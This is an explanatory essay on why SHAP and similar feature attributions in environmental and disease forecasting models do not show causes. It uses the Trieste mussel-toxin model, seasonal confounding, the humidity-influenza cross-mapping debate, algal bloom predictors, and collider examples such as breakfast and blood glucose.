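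Marzidovšek and colleagues cite two works as laboratory proof that isolated *D. fortii* cells make DSP toxins. One is the Japanese plankton study, and the other reports the first culture of a different species, *D. acuminata*. The claim is sound, but *Assimilation, Accumulation, and Metabolism of Dinophysistoxins (DTXs) and Pectenotoxins (PTXs)*, a 2015 feeding experiment by Matsushima, Uchida and colleagues, supports it better. They grew *D. fortii* in the laboratory and fed it to three scallops for four days. Each scallop filtered about 770,000 cells from the water and retained 7% to 23% of the cells' DSP toxin.

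The researchers intervened in the sense of do(X) by deciding how many algae the scallops received, so no season or river could have caused both the algae and the toxin. The experiment was small and used a Japanese strain that made a close relative of okadaic acid, the main DSP toxin in Slovenian mussels. Henigman and colleagues supply some of the missing local evidence. They found a correlation of 0.611 between *D. fortii* counts and okadaic acid in mussels in Slovenian waters, and concluded that this species is probably the toxin's main source there.

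Without the laboratory work, that correlation would be much less convincing. Reguera and colleagues describe how the Dutch researcher Marie Kat investigated a series of poisonings between 1961 and 1976. She first blamed *Prorocentrum*, another group of algae, because it dominated the water samples and its remains were in the mussels' guts. *D. acuminata* was also present, but at too low a density to attract attention. When Kat fed cultured *Prorocentrum* to mussels, she could not reproduce the toxicity, and she later attributed the outbreaks to *D. acuminata*. A model trained on her field counts could easily have ranked *Prorocentrum* above *D. acuminata*.

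The evidence for some of the model's other algae is weaker. *Toxin Profiles of Okadaic Acid Analogues and Other Lipophilic Toxins in Dinophysis*, a study of Japanese coastal waters, found mainly pectenotoxin in *D. caudata* and *D. tripos*, with at most traces of DSP toxins. Reguera and colleagues report DSP toxin in *D. caudata* cells from Ireland and Galicia and note that toxicity varies more between strains than between species. Since the mouse test also responded to pectenotoxins, *D. caudata* might have predicted positive results in the early years while contributing little DSP toxin. *P. rotundatum* may carry only toxins that it takes from its prey.

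No comparable experiment supports a causal role for the freshwater inputs. Such a role is plausible, since river water can create the layered conditions in which *Dinophysis* thrives. The journal version goes further and treats the importance of river flow and rain as a sign that they influence this layering, and possibly also act through nutrients. But the forest would rank river flow just as high if the flow only coincided with the conditions that favour the algae.

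*A decade-long study on harmful dinoflagellate blooms and biotoxin contamination in mussels*, by Zoffoli, Pezzolesi and colleagues, examined records from the Italian side of the Adriatic from 2012 to 2022. From 2015, okadaic acid and related toxins became the most common group in the mussels, in association with *D. fortii* and *D. acuminata* in autumn. Zoffoli and colleagues think that rising temperature and salinity probably caused the change by reducing the mixing of the water. In the Trieste model, however, high salinity lowers the forecast. Both findings could be right, because the study describes a shift over several years on a different coast, while the Trieste model compares individual samples. Neither group could change the salinity to test its effect, so the effect of fresh water on toxicity remains uncertain.

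### "Drivers" and "influence"

Marzidovšek and colleagues usually describe their results as facts about the model. In the abstract, they accurately call the algae and freshwater inputs the "best predictors" of outbreaks, and in the conclusions they say, also accurately, that these inputs have "the greatest influence on predictions".

Other passages are easier to misread. The researchers call river flow and salinity "influential abiotic factors" when discussing the behavior of *Dinophysis* populations, so a reader could think these factors influence the algae. They also say that explainable models offer insights into "complex interactions between marine organisms and their environment". Their warning that correlation does not imply causation appears near the end of the discussion, but not in the abstract or conclusions, which busy readers are more likely to see.

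The thesis has a similar inconsistency. In the introduction, Marzidovšek warns that training a model to predict well does not guarantee a correct understanding of causal dependencies. But in the closing chapter, he writes that the methods applied to the mussel data enable "a better understanding of the dynamics of the marine ecosystem".

The researchers give a trade ban as an example of a response to a warning. A ban protects consumers whether river flow causes the toxicity or merely accompanies it, so the proposal does not depend on a causal reading. An explanation could help an official decide whether to believe a particular warning, such as by showing that it rests on a high count of *D. fortii*. The researchers conclude that explanations make the models suitable for early warning by increasing trustworthiness, but they report no trial in which officials or growers used them.

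### One explained prediction

The researchers also used SHAP to explain a single case, a September sample that the forest correctly classified as toxic. The forest's average prediction, or base value, was 0.33, and its output for this case was 0.58. The inputs that mattered most were:

| Input | Value in this case | Median in the records | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DSP-producing algae | 460 cells per litre | 30 | Raised it |
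| *D. fortii* | 330 cells per litre | 0 | Raised it |
| Sunshine over 20 days | 187.5 hours | 168 hours | Raised it |
| Soča flow, summed over 30 days | 1,174 | 2,580 | Lowered it |
| Salinity | 37.67 | 36.99 | Lowered it |
| Month | September | – | Lowered it |

An official could easily read 0.58 as a 58% chance of toxic mussels. But the base value of 0.33 matches the rebalanced training data, in which one case in three was positive, while only 12% of the real tests were. A standard correction multiplies the odds of the output by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

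0.58 / 0.42 × (136 / 996) / (1 / 2) ≈ 0.38

Odds of 0.38 correspond to a probability of about 27%. This assumes that the forest's outputs behave like probabilities and that rebalancing changed only the proportions of positives and negatives. The true figure could be lower still, because the 211 conflicting negatives were deleted. Even 27% is more than twice the usual rate, so the warning would still be useful, though much less certain.

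The algal counts are the easiest part of the explanation to accept, given the laboratory evidence. They alone would also have been enough for the decision tree to predict toxic mussels, because its first rule does so at 330 cells of *D. fortii*, whatever the month, river flow or salinity.

Sunshine is harder to interpret. Marzidovšek and colleagues describe it as long day length, which they treat as a proxy for warm, stable summer conditions. The dataset lists it in hours, and the total is equivalent to about 9.4 hours a day. Hours of sunshine depend on both cloud and day length, so this input could be a proxy for several conditions that the forest's inputs don't measure directly.

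Three inputs lowered this forecast. The researchers write that the model "correctly identified" two of them, low river flow and high salinity, as unfavourable to a positive result, but that the third, the month, "led to a bias". Yet the mussels were toxic, so all three inputs moved the forecast away from the right answer. The researchers judged them differently because low flow and high salinity fitted their understanding of *Dinophysis*, whereas a negative contribution from September contradicted their monitoring records.

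Those records make the sign surprising. September had 31 positive tests, 23% of the total for the whole year, and October had the second most, with 24. In the chemical tests that Henigman and colleagues analysed, all 17 results above the legal limit fell between September and November. The journal version kept the word "bias" but did not explain how the forest produced this sign for September.

A count of positives is an incomplete measure of a month's risk, because the laboratory also ran many more tests in autumn than in winter. The forest also received 13 inputs besides the month, several of them seasonal, so the negative contribution does not necessarily mean that the forest predicted low risk in September.

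## How season makes unrelated variables look like causes

The month can improve a forecast only because other things tend to happen at the same time each year, whereas salinity and algal counts are themselves physical conditions in the bay. A SHAP value for "September", like the puzzling negative one in the Trieste forecast, is therefore hard to interpret until someone works out which of these things the month stands for.

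Season also complicates the physical inputs. *The calendar of epidemics* (Martinez, 2018) surveys more than 60 infectious diseases, most of which are seasonal. In the northern hemisphere, influenza peaks in winter, and polio used to peak in summer. Polio would probably have correlated strongly with bathing suit sales, which did not cause it. Martinez argues that if "everything is seasonal", then everything will vary together, usually with some delay, so a shared seasonal pattern is not useful evidence that one variable drives another.

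### What the month stands for

In a mussel bay, the month could stand for any of these:

| What changes with the month | Possible link to toxic mussels | Could an authority change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Day length | Algae need light to grow | No |
| Water temperature | Algae grow at different rates in warm and cool water | Hardly, in an open bay |
| Stratification (layering of the water) | Layered water can favour *Dinophysis* | Perhaps a little, by regulating river flow |
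| Farming | Rain washes fertiliser into rivers | Yes, by limiting when and how much farmers spread |
| Tourism | Visitors add to the sewage | Yes, by improving treatment |
| Sampling habits | More tests find more toxic mussels | Yes, but the mussels would stay the same |

Several conditions in a lake can change together with the season. *Are more data always better?* (Atton Beckmann, Werther and colleagues, 2025) describes Blelham Tarn, a small lake in the English Lake District whose water is usually layered from spring to late autumn. Nutrients reach it from a village sewage works and from land where sheep graze. Diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, bloom in spring, and other types follow in summer, including cyanobacteria. In a model of this lake, "July" would stand for warm, layered water, a different community of algae, and possibly a change in nutrients.

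In disease models, the month may stand in for human behaviour. Martinez notes that measles spreads more during school terms, when children are together. In Niger, researchers believe measles is seasonal mainly because people move in and out of the cities.

An authority can't change the month, so the intervention do(month = March) doesn't describe anything it could do in September. It could move the harvest to March, but that wouldn't change when the algae grow. Moving the harvest might still protect consumers, and planning it requires only a forecast of when mussels are usually toxic. Making September safer would require changing a cause of the toxicity, and a high attribution score for the month doesn't show whether that cause is sewage, which an authority could reduce, or sunlight.

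Season affects the weather, including water temperature, and it also affects blooms through light, nutrients and anything else that follows the calendar. Because season is a confounder, warm water and blooms will occur together even if temperature has no effect on blooms.

### Warm water that has no effect

In a hypothetical year with two equally long seasons, the risk of toxic mussels is 0.30 in summer and 0.05 in winter. The water is warm on 90% of summer days and 10% of winter days, but its temperature has no effect on the mussels.

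Nine out of ten warm days fall in summer, so a model that receives only the temperature will learn:

warm water: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275

cool water: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075

The average risk is 0.175, so the SHAP value of temperature is +0.10 on a warm day and −0.10 on a cool one, which makes temperature look like a cause. An official might conclude that cooling the water would cut the risk by almost three quarters, but it would not change the risk at all.

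If the developer adds the month, the model can learn the real risk in each season, and the temperature no longer helps:

| Type of day | Share of the year | Real risk | Forecast from temperature only | Forecast from temperature and month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm summer day | 45% | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| Cool summer day | 5% | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Warm winter day | 5% | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
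| Cool winter day | 45% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

The temperature-only model is nearly right on the 90% of days when the weather is typical for the season. But during a warm spell in winter, it predicts a risk of 0.275 when the true risk is 0.05, and officials might close the harvest unnecessarily. A cool spell in summer is more dangerous, because the model predicts a risk of 0.075 when the true risk is 0.30.

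An overall accuracy score barely reveals this problem. The average squared error is 0.134 for the temperature-only model and 0.129 for the model with both inputs. Predicting the average risk every day would give 0.144, so the temperature-only model looks reasonable.

In the model with both inputs, temperature's permutation importance and marginal SHAP values fall to zero. Its conditional SHAP values remain nonzero, as rain's did in the salinity example. The conditional values for temperature and month are +0.05 and +0.075 on a warm summer day, and +0.05 and −0.175 in the warm winter spell.

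### A poor thermometer

Adding the month worked so well because season was the only common cause and the month recorded it perfectly. Feature attributions can also give the month credit that belongs to another input.

Now suppose temperature is the only driver. The risk is 0.30 when the water is warm and 0.05 when it is cool, whatever the season. Season affects risk only through water temperature, and the water is warm on 90% of summer days and 10% of winter days, as before. With accurate readings, a model would need only the temperature, and the month would receive no attribution.

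But suppose the recorded temperature is wrong on 30% of days, perhaps because staff measure it at the surface and the algae live several metres down. The best forecasts that a model can make from the month and the recorded temperature are then:

| Recorded temperature | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.289 | 0.101 |
| Cool | 0.249 | 0.061 |

The forecast depends much more on the month than on the thermometer reading, because the month predicts the real temperature better. Guessing "warm" in summer and "cool" in winter is right on 90% of days, while the thermometer is right on only 70%. For a summer day with a warm reading, the marginal SHAP values are +0.094 for the month and +0.020 for the temperature reading. An analyst might conclude that temperature hardly matters and look for another seasonal cause, even though there is none.

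A chart with the month near the top and temperature near the bottom could therefore come from a bay where temperature has no effect on risk or from one where only temperature affects it. If temperature has no effect, summer days with warm and cool readings carry the same risk. In this example, where only temperature matters, the risks are 0.289 and 0.249 respectively. Reliably detecting that gap would take about 4,300 summer tests (80% power at the 5% significance level). The Trieste record has 1,132 tests for all seasons over 28 years, so a better thermometer would help more than waiting for more data.

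### What analysts do about the month

Some analysts drop the month from the inputs, which removes it from the chart, but the model may still be able to infer the season from other inputs. In the example with no temperature effect, dropping the month produces the temperature-only model, in which temperature falsely appears to be a driver and which makes mistakes in unusual weather. The Blelham Tarn models have no calendar input, but their 13 variables include water and air temperature, which carry a good deal of information about the time of year.

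Removing the month from a model may barely reduce its accuracy even when season matters, because environmental inputs often carry overlapping information. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for the interpretation of ensemble learning performance*, Park, Seong and colleagues (2024) estimated chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains, from 23 water-quality and weather variables. They added the variables in order of SHAP importance, and performance levelled off after about five. This result is useful for choosing which sensors to buy, but it does not show that the other 18 variables have no effect on algae.

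Another response is to change how the model receives the month. As a plain number, December (12) is as far as possible from January (1). Cyclic encoding replaces the number with two coordinates on a circle:

sin(2π × month / 12) and cos(2π × month / 12)

Cyclic encoding places December next to January, which helps methods that depend on distances between cases, such as the SMOTE procedure that created artificial toxic cases for the Trieste model. An artificial case halfway between a December case and a January case then falls around New Year, whereas with plain numbers it would fall in the middle of the year. Random forests benefit less because they can split plain numbers anywhere, although they need two splits to separate winter from the rest of the year.

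Cyclic encoding makes the explanation harder to read because it splits the month's credit between two inputs, a sine and a cosine. The sine is the same for January and May, so its bar on a chart means little by itself. An analyst can add the two SHAP values, or shuffle both columns together to get a single permutation importance. The encoding does not solve the causal problem, because the two inputs still only describe the calendar.

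Removing the seasonal average is more effective. The analyst subtracts each month's average over all years from the readings for that month. The difference, called an *anomaly*, shows whether the water was warmer or cooler than usual for the time of year. In the example where temperature has no effect, this method correctly shows that unusually warm days are no riskier than others.

Anomalies can still have common causes. A stormy autumn may bring a swollen river, less sunshine and more mixing of the water at the same time, all unusual for the season. Subtracting the seasonal average also discards real evidence. In the thermometer example, the difference between summer and winter accounts for 64% of the real variation in temperature. Removing it leaves most of the reading errors in place, so the effect of temperature becomes even harder to see.

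Atton Beckmann and colleagues used a related technique called *differencing*. They subtracted the previous fortnight's chlorophyll from the current value and trained their models to predict the change. They did this to improve the forecasts, and report that it removed the seasonal pattern and the long-term trend from the chlorophyll record. Causal analysis calls for more caution, because differencing a smooth yearly cycle sampled every two weeks shrinks it to about a quarter of its size and shifts it by about three months, but doesn't remove it. Noise may hide what is left, but temperature could still predict whether the algae are about to increase just because it indicates the season.

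Comparing cases within the same month follows the rule for confounders. In the no-effect example, warm and cool days in the same season have identical risks, so temperature no longer looks like a cause. But conditions also change within a month. Suppose the risk rises from 10% in early September to 30% in late September, while the share of warm days falls from 80% to 20%. Temperature again has no effect, but over the whole month the risk is 14% on warm days and 26% on cool ones, so warm water appears to protect the mussels.

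An analyst could compare days within the same week instead, but would soon run out of cases. Outside September and October, the Trieste record contains only 81 positive tests, or about eight per calendar month over 28 years.

### Evidence from unusual years

Martinez suggests looking at differences between years, which are easier to learn from than the seasonal pattern. In a thought experiment, researchers build three models of a summer disease, each based on one variable: temperature, day length or bathing suit sales. All three reproduce the summer peak. But if some years have larger or later outbreaks that the number of susceptible people cannot explain, only the model that uses the real driver should predict those differences.

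Comparing years is sensible, but two of these examples show its limits. Day length on a given date is the same every year, so it cannot explain why one summer was worse than another, even if it causes the summer peak. Bathing suit sales probably rise in hot summers, so if heat drives the disease, sales will also help predict the bad years. Comparing years removes correlations that come from the calendar, but not those that come from the weather.

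Martinez recommends testing candidate drivers in a model of how the disease spreads. Measles and whooping cough can cause epidemics every few years even though their transmission is seasonal, because an outbreak also needs enough people without immunity. A simple correlation with the weather would not account for immunity.

### When the seasons shift

The month is a useful proxy only as long as the same conditions return on the same dates. Climate change alters some of these conditions but not others. For example, the water in November may become warmer while the length of the day stays the same.

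Suppose that the share of warm winter days rises from 10% to 40%. What happens to the forecasts depends on the real driver:

- If temperature is the driver and the thermometer is poor, the real winter risk doubles from 0.075 to 0.15. The model that uses the month and the recorded temperature raises its average winter forecast only from 0.075 to 0.080, because it has learned that winter is safe.
- If temperature has no effect, the real winter risk stays at 0.05. The temperature-only model nevertheless raises its average winter forecast from 0.095 to 0.155.

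A forecast that relies on the month responds too slowly in one bay, and a forecast that relies on temperature responds to an irrelevant change in the other. A developer would have to know the driver in each bay to choose between month and temperature, and the attributions from the old records could look much the same in both bays.

A random split of old records, like the one in the Trieste study, will not reveal this weakness, because the month means the same thing in both parts. Testing on later years is a better check. Atton Beckmann and colleagues set aside the years from 2008 onwards for testing, and point out that changes in climate, land use and management could make old records a hindrance. Performance generally kept improving as they added training data beyond five years, though by smaller and smaller amounts, so the old data were apparently still useful for that lake. However, these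 models had no calendar input that could go out of date, and one lake cannot represent all the others.

Disease seasons may shift too. *Climate change could reshape flu seasons across the Americas, study finds* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes research that combined a model of flu transmission with projections from ten climate models. By the end of the century, the researchers expect somewhat milder flu seasons in many places with cold winters. Some tropical regions could have stronger outbreaks, or outbreaks at a different time of year. A flu model trained on today's records to predict cases from the month would then need retraining.

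### Does humidity drive influenza?

Flu outbreaks in temperate countries come in winter, when the air is cold and contains little moisture, days are short, and people gather indoors. Deyle and colleagues (2016), in *Global environmental drivers of influenza*, tried to overcome this confounding with convergent cross mapping, which they describe as "a robust test for causality that does not require correlation". They analysed nearly 20 years of World Health Organization records, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Uncovers Pattern in Global Flu Outbreaks*.

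They concluded that absolute humidity (the amount of water vapour in the air) and, to a lesser extent, temperature drive flu outbreaks around the world. Both very dry and very humid air favoured flu, a U-shaped effect whose direction changed at about 75 °F (24 °C). People can change indoor humidity, unlike the month, and The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reported that the researchers suggested using humidifiers in schools and hospitals.

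Convergent cross mapping starts from the idea that an effect carries traces of its cause. If humidity drives flu, then the recent history of flu cases should contain information about humidity. Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, explain the procedure, which would work like this for humidity and flu:

1. Choose a week and write down the number of flu cases in that week and in a few earlier ones.
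2. Search the records for other weeks with a similar recent history of flu.
3. Average the humidity in those weeks, giving more weight to the closest matches. This is the estimate for the chosen week.
4. Repeat this for many weeks and calculate the correlation between estimated and real humidity, known as the cross-map skill.
5. Repeat everything with more data. If humidity drives flu, the estimates should improve, which is why the method is called "convergent".

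If humidity can be estimated from flu data, that is evidence that humidity drives flu, though it is easy to get the direction backwards. The theory behind this inference concerns systems in which the past fully determines the future.

Seasonality makes it hard to tell whether humidity affects flu. If cases have risen for weeks and have just started to fall, it is probably late winter, and the air is probably dry. Past flu cases can therefore be used to estimate humidity, whether or not humidity affects flu. Past bathing suit sales could be used the same way, because they also indicate the time of year.

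In *Does influenza drive absolute humidity?*, Baskerville and Cobey (2017) ran the test in the opposite direction, and it also indicated that flu drives humidity. Since flu doesn't change the weather, they argued that the method could not be trusted to separate a real driver from a shared seasonal cycle.

Deyle and colleagues replied that their critics had misunderstood *synchrony*. When one variable drives another very strongly, the two move so closely together that either can be used to estimate the other. Flu can therefore falsely appear to drive humidity even when humidity really does affect flu. They also defended their use of seasonal surrogates, which are artificial humidity records that keep the real record's average yearly cycle but shuffle the departures from that cycle. If estimates from flu history match the real humidity better than they match the surrogates, the link must involve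 more than the average yearly cycle.

The point about synchrony is correct, and Yuan and Shou also list synchrony as a known way for the method to fail. The absurd result therefore does not prove humidity harmless. But synchrony and a shared seasonal cycle can look alike, which also makes the original finding less convincing.

The argument therefore depends on the surrogates, which apply much the same idea as Martinez's unusual years. In *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, published the year before the exchange, Cobey and Baskerville (2016) tried a surrogate test of this kind on simulated epidemics. They simulated two strains of a disease with seasonal transmission and chose whether one strain affected the other. The test often detected effects that did not exist.

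One likely reason is that real anomalies tend to persist, so a dry week often follows another dry week. Shuffling destroys this pattern, and real data may therefore score higher than the surrogates even when the variables are unrelated. Yuan and Shou show the problem with a simpler test that shuffles the records of unrelated island populations. Between 30% and 92% of the correlations were significant under this test, when only 5% should have been.

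Cobey and Baskerville also tested other versions of the method. Even with 1,000 years of perfect monthly data, the basic convergence test always detected an effect of one strain on the other when there was none. A stricter version, which requires the effect to contain more information about the cause's past than about its present or future, did much better. But when the transmission rate of one strain drifted slightly over 100 years, this version detected a false effect in 44 of 100 simulations, compared with none or one when the rate was constant. This is a concern for using it on records from a changing climate.

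Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, simulated ten years of weekly cases of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another winter infection, with the same seasonal influence on both. Convergent cross mapping detected 72.1% of the real interactions between the viruses, but correctly reported no interaction in only 33.1% of the cases without one. Generalized additive models, a type of regression that allows for curved relationships, detected 85.2% of the real interactions and correctly reported none in 72.5% of the cases without one, but could not show which virus was affecting the other.

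These simulations involve two diseases, and the method might do better with humidity because instruments measure it more accurately than clinics count infections. Still, seasonal data are clearly a problem for this family of methods. *Usefulness and limitations of convergent cross sorting and continuity scaling methods*, which tests two related techniques, also finds that synchrony makes false causal links more likely and recommends further checks for strongly seasonal records.

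The best evidence that humidity affects flu comes from the laboratory, where researchers can set the humidity themselves. In *Absolute humidity modulates influenza survival, transmission, and seasonality*, Shaman and Kohn (2009) reanalysed earlier experiments on the virus. Absolute humidity explained 90% of the variation in the virus's survival and 50% of the variation in its transmission. Relative humidity, which compares the moisture in the air with the most it could hold at that temperature, explained only 36% and 12%.

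Correlated variables complicate even these experiments. Marr, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanistic insights into the effect of humidity on airborne influenza virus survival*, point out that only warm air can hold much water vapour, and that the virus decays faster in warm air. They found that temperature and relative humidity together predict the results as well as absolute humidity does. The experiments support an effect of air conditions on the virus, but they don't show how much of it comes from moisture and how much from warmth.

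Population data are consistent with such an effect. The 2026 study described by Brown University School of Public Health fitted a transmission model to records from 81 locations in the Americas and also found that flu spreads more easily in very dry and very humid air. The researchers note that vaccination, human behaviour and the evolution of the virus also matter.

None of this establishes that humidifiers would reduce infections in a school. Deyle and colleagues analysed outbreaks in whole countries, but children catch flu from one another indoors, where heating and ventilation also affect the air. If the effect is U-shaped, a humidifier that helps in a dry winter classroom could increase infections in a warm, humid one.

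## Inputs that are effects, intermediate steps or linked by a shared effect

Attributions can mislead even without a common cause such as season, which affects both the inputs and the outcome. Some inputs rank high because the algae produced them, and others rank low because the model also receives a later step in the same causal chain. An input can even get a misleading sign if the model uses it to correct another input, as may have happened with September in the Trieste forecast.

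### Inputs that algae produce

Western Lake Erie receives a heavy load of nutrients and often has blooms. *Predicting Harmful Algal Blooms Using Explainable Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several models that predict the lake's chlorophyll-a, the algal pigment. The models were trained on records from seven monitoring stations from 2013 to 2019 and tested on records from 2020. In the most accurate model, a neural network, the inputs with the largest SHAP values were particulate organic nitrogen, particulate organic carbon and total phosphorus.

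Particulate matter is the material that a fine filter catches. Algal cells contain organic carbon and nitrogen, and the filter catches them too. During a bloom, the cells may account for much of the carbon and nitrogen on the filter, so these two inputs come close to measuring the bloom itself. Algae can change most of the model's other inputs as well:

| Input | How algae can change it |
|---|---|
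| Particulate organic carbon and nitrogen | The cells contain both |
| Total phosphorus | The cells contain phosphorus |
| Turbidity, suspended solids and Secchi depth (how far down a white disc stays visible) | The cells cloud the water |
| Dissolved oxygen | Living algae release oxygen in daylight, and decaying algae use it up |
| Ammonia, nitrate, nitrite and dissolved phosphorus | Growing algae take them up |
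| Earlier chlorophyll-a | It measures the algae already present |

Of the inputs, only water temperature and conductivity are largely independent of the algae. Phosphorus feeds algae and is also part of their cells, so its SHAP value reflects both a cause and an effect of algal growth.

The researchers nevertheless call the three top inputs the "primary drivers" of chlorophyll-a and advise managers to focus on "controlling these key parameters to reduce bloom risks". In the conclusions, they describe the correlation more cautiously as "a potential link that warrants further investigation", but also use the term "key drivers".

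Reducing nutrient pollution may well be good advice. The researchers cite ecological work showing that phosphorus often limits algal growth, which supports the advice much better than the SHAP ranking does. The ranking is weak support because particulate carbon and nitrogen would rank high even if they came entirely from algae caught on the filter.

An invented lake shows how far an effect can outrank a cause. Nutrients are high in half of the samples. Blooms occur in 50% of high-nutrient samples and 10% of low-nutrient ones. Particulate carbon is high in 90% of samples with a bloom and 10% of samples without one. The best forecasts from nutrients and carbon together are:

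| | High carbon | Low carbon |
|---|---|---|
| High nutrients | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Low nutrients | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When both inputs are high, the marginal SHAP values are +0.46 for carbon and +0.14 for nutrients. A manager who followed this ranking would start with carbon. But removing carbon from the water without removing the algae would prevent no blooms, whereas lowering nutrients would cut the frequency of blooms from 50% to 10%.

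In *Integrating advanced deep learning with ecological indicators for accurate prediction*, Hridoy, Schneider and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake with oxygen. Their best model detected blooms with 99.5% accuracy, and low dissolved oxygen was its strongest predictor. They list oxygen depletion among the "dominant bloom drivers" in the abstract and write in the discussion that dissolved oxygen "primarily governs bloom occurrence". Yet in the same discussion, they attribute the link to the loss of oxygen as blooms decay, which would make low oxygen an effect of the blooms.

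The inputs also included two measures of chlorophyll and a "Bloom Index". The researchers recognised that the index might reveal the outcome, so they removed it and retrained the models. The best model's accuracy did not change, which they took as a sign that the models had learned meaningful ecological relationships. But the retrained models still used the two chlorophyll measures and the oxygen readings, any of which could indicate a bloom that had already begun. Hridoy and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that an overlap between inputs and outcome may partly explain the high accuracy.

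Their data make causal conclusions harder still. A neural network generated 1,500 of the 2,000 records by imitating the other 500. These generated records can reproduce the correlations in the originals, but they add no evidence about which variable affects which.

A bloom's effect on a nutrient can also reverse the nutrient's apparent role. In these records, phosphorus was lower when a bloom was present, which readers could mistake for evidence that adding phosphorus prevents blooms. Hridoy and colleagues suggest that the algae had used up the phosphorus. This explanation is incomplete, because total phosphorus normally includes the phosphorus inside the cells.

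It works better for dissolved nutrients. *Ecological assessment of physico-chemical factors influencing the diversity and abundance of cyanobacteria* reports that in four lakes in Côte d'Ivoire, nutrients were lower where chlorophyll-a was higher, which "may reflect rapid nutrient assimilation" by growing algae. The paper also suggests that respiration explains why oxygen was lower where there were more algae.

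Effects can still be useful predictors. An hourly oxygen sensor could reveal a bloom long before anyone counts cells under a microscope. However, if oxygen falls mainly when a bloom decays, a warning based on it will come late. The 99.5% accuracy does not show how early the model could warn, because Hridoy and colleagues split their records at random, which they note is not a chronological forecasting test.

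The Trieste model mostly avoids this problem because toxin in the mussels does not change the algae, the river or the weather. But its inputs include several steps of one causal chain.

### Early steps in a causal chain

With rain added at the start, the chain that Marzidovšek and colleagues describe is:

rain → river flow → salinity → layering → algae → toxin

Their model's inputs cover every step before the toxin except the layering. If the chain is right and the measurements are good, a model like this should assign little importance to rain, even if rain starts the process.

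The chain can be simplified so that rain, river flow, freshness of the surface water and algae are each high or low with equal probability. River flow, freshness and algae each match the step before them on 90% of days. The mussels have a 55% risk of being toxic when there are many algae and a 5% risk when there are few. There are no confounders, so every association comes from the links in the chain.

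The table covers a day when every step is high. In each model, one input gets all the marginal SHAP credit and the others get zero.

| Inputs the model receives | Input that gets all the credit | Its SHAP value | Effect of changing that input from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, flow, freshness, algae | Algae | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Rain, flow, freshness | Freshness | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Rain, flow | Flow | +0.16 | +0.32 |
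| Rain | Rain | +0.13 | +0.26 |

Rain gets no attribution in the first three models, although its effect on the mussels is the same in all four. Rain affects the toxin only through the algae, so the rain record cannot improve a model's forecast once the model has the algal count.

Conditional SHAP values divide the credit more evenly. In the model with all four inputs, they are +0.113 for algae, +0.063 for freshness, +0.043 for flow and +0.032 for rain. The earlier steps may still seem to get too little credit. Changing the rain would have about half the effect of changing the algae, but rain gets less than a third as much credit.

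In a simple chain, the ranking mostly reflects how close each input is to the outcome. But an authority can usually do more about the early steps, as in the dam example, and those steps may also give more warning. A model based on rain and river flow would be less accurate than one that includes algal counts, but it could warn growers before the algae multiply.

An analyst who wants to estimate the river's overall effect could train a model without salinity and algae as inputs. The river's attribution would then include its effects through them. In a real bay, it would also include effects of the season.

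The ranking in the Trieste study does not follow the chain exactly. By permutation importance, the flow of the Soča came third, ahead of salinity, although salinity is the later step. Measurement quality may explain this. Flow was recorded daily, but salinity was measured monthly, and the researchers filled some gaps in the salinity data with readings from the nearest station up to 30 days earlier or later. Flow over the previous month might therefore have indicated the layering of the water better than the salinity data did.

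Nutrients in the river water, or the season, could also have put flow above salinity.

### Breakfast and blood glucose

An input can receive a large attribution even if it has no connection with the outcome. Suppose an optical sensor responds to both algae and mud, and a second sensor responds only to mud. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives the amount of algae:

algae = first reading − second reading

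A linear model would learn weights of +1 and −1. If the first sensor reads 9 and the second reads 2, the model correctly estimates 7 units of algae. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that mud suppresses algae, although the two are unrelated in this example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same equation for a general signal and disturbance.

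The first reading is a collider because both algae and mud affect it. The mud reading is a *suppressor*, an input that helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another input. According to *Feature salience* (2026), theory and experiments show that popular attribution methods regularly give importance to suppressors, even when the suppressors alone carry no information about the outcome.

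Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe (2026) illustrate the problem with a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their invented data, 15% of patients have diabetes, and glucose follows this equation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (carbohydrate eaten) + 40 × (diabetes) + random variation

Diabetes counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. What patients eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider. For a patient with a reading of 135, the equation and the spread of the random variation imply:

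| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 99% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 100 | Less than 1% |

A large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading, but after a small one, diabetes is the more likely explanation. A good model will therefore lower its forecast of diabetes as carbohydrate rises, and carbohydrate will get negative SHAP values after a large breakfast. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values prevent this mistake, because the model does use breakfast in this way.

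For that reason, it is not quite right to call the attribution false. The negative value correctly describes how the model uses breakfast to interpret glucose, but it is wrong to treat it as a fact about breakfast and diabetes. The doctor would make more mistakes without knowing about breakfast, and a developer who deleted the column because breakfast does not cause diabetes would make the model worse.

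In another invented example, a real cause gets an attribution with the wrong sign. Body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise blood glucose and a measure of average blood sugar. On its own, high BMI is associated with more diabetes. But among patients with the same blood results, a high BMI accounts for some of the blood sugar, so diabetes is less likely. This negative association outweighs the positive one, so high BMI gets negative Shapley values overall.

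The same could happen in environmental data. If a pollutant harms fish and also affects a sensor that detects the harm, a model that includes the sensor's readings might make the pollutant look beneficial.

### What cc-Shapley changes

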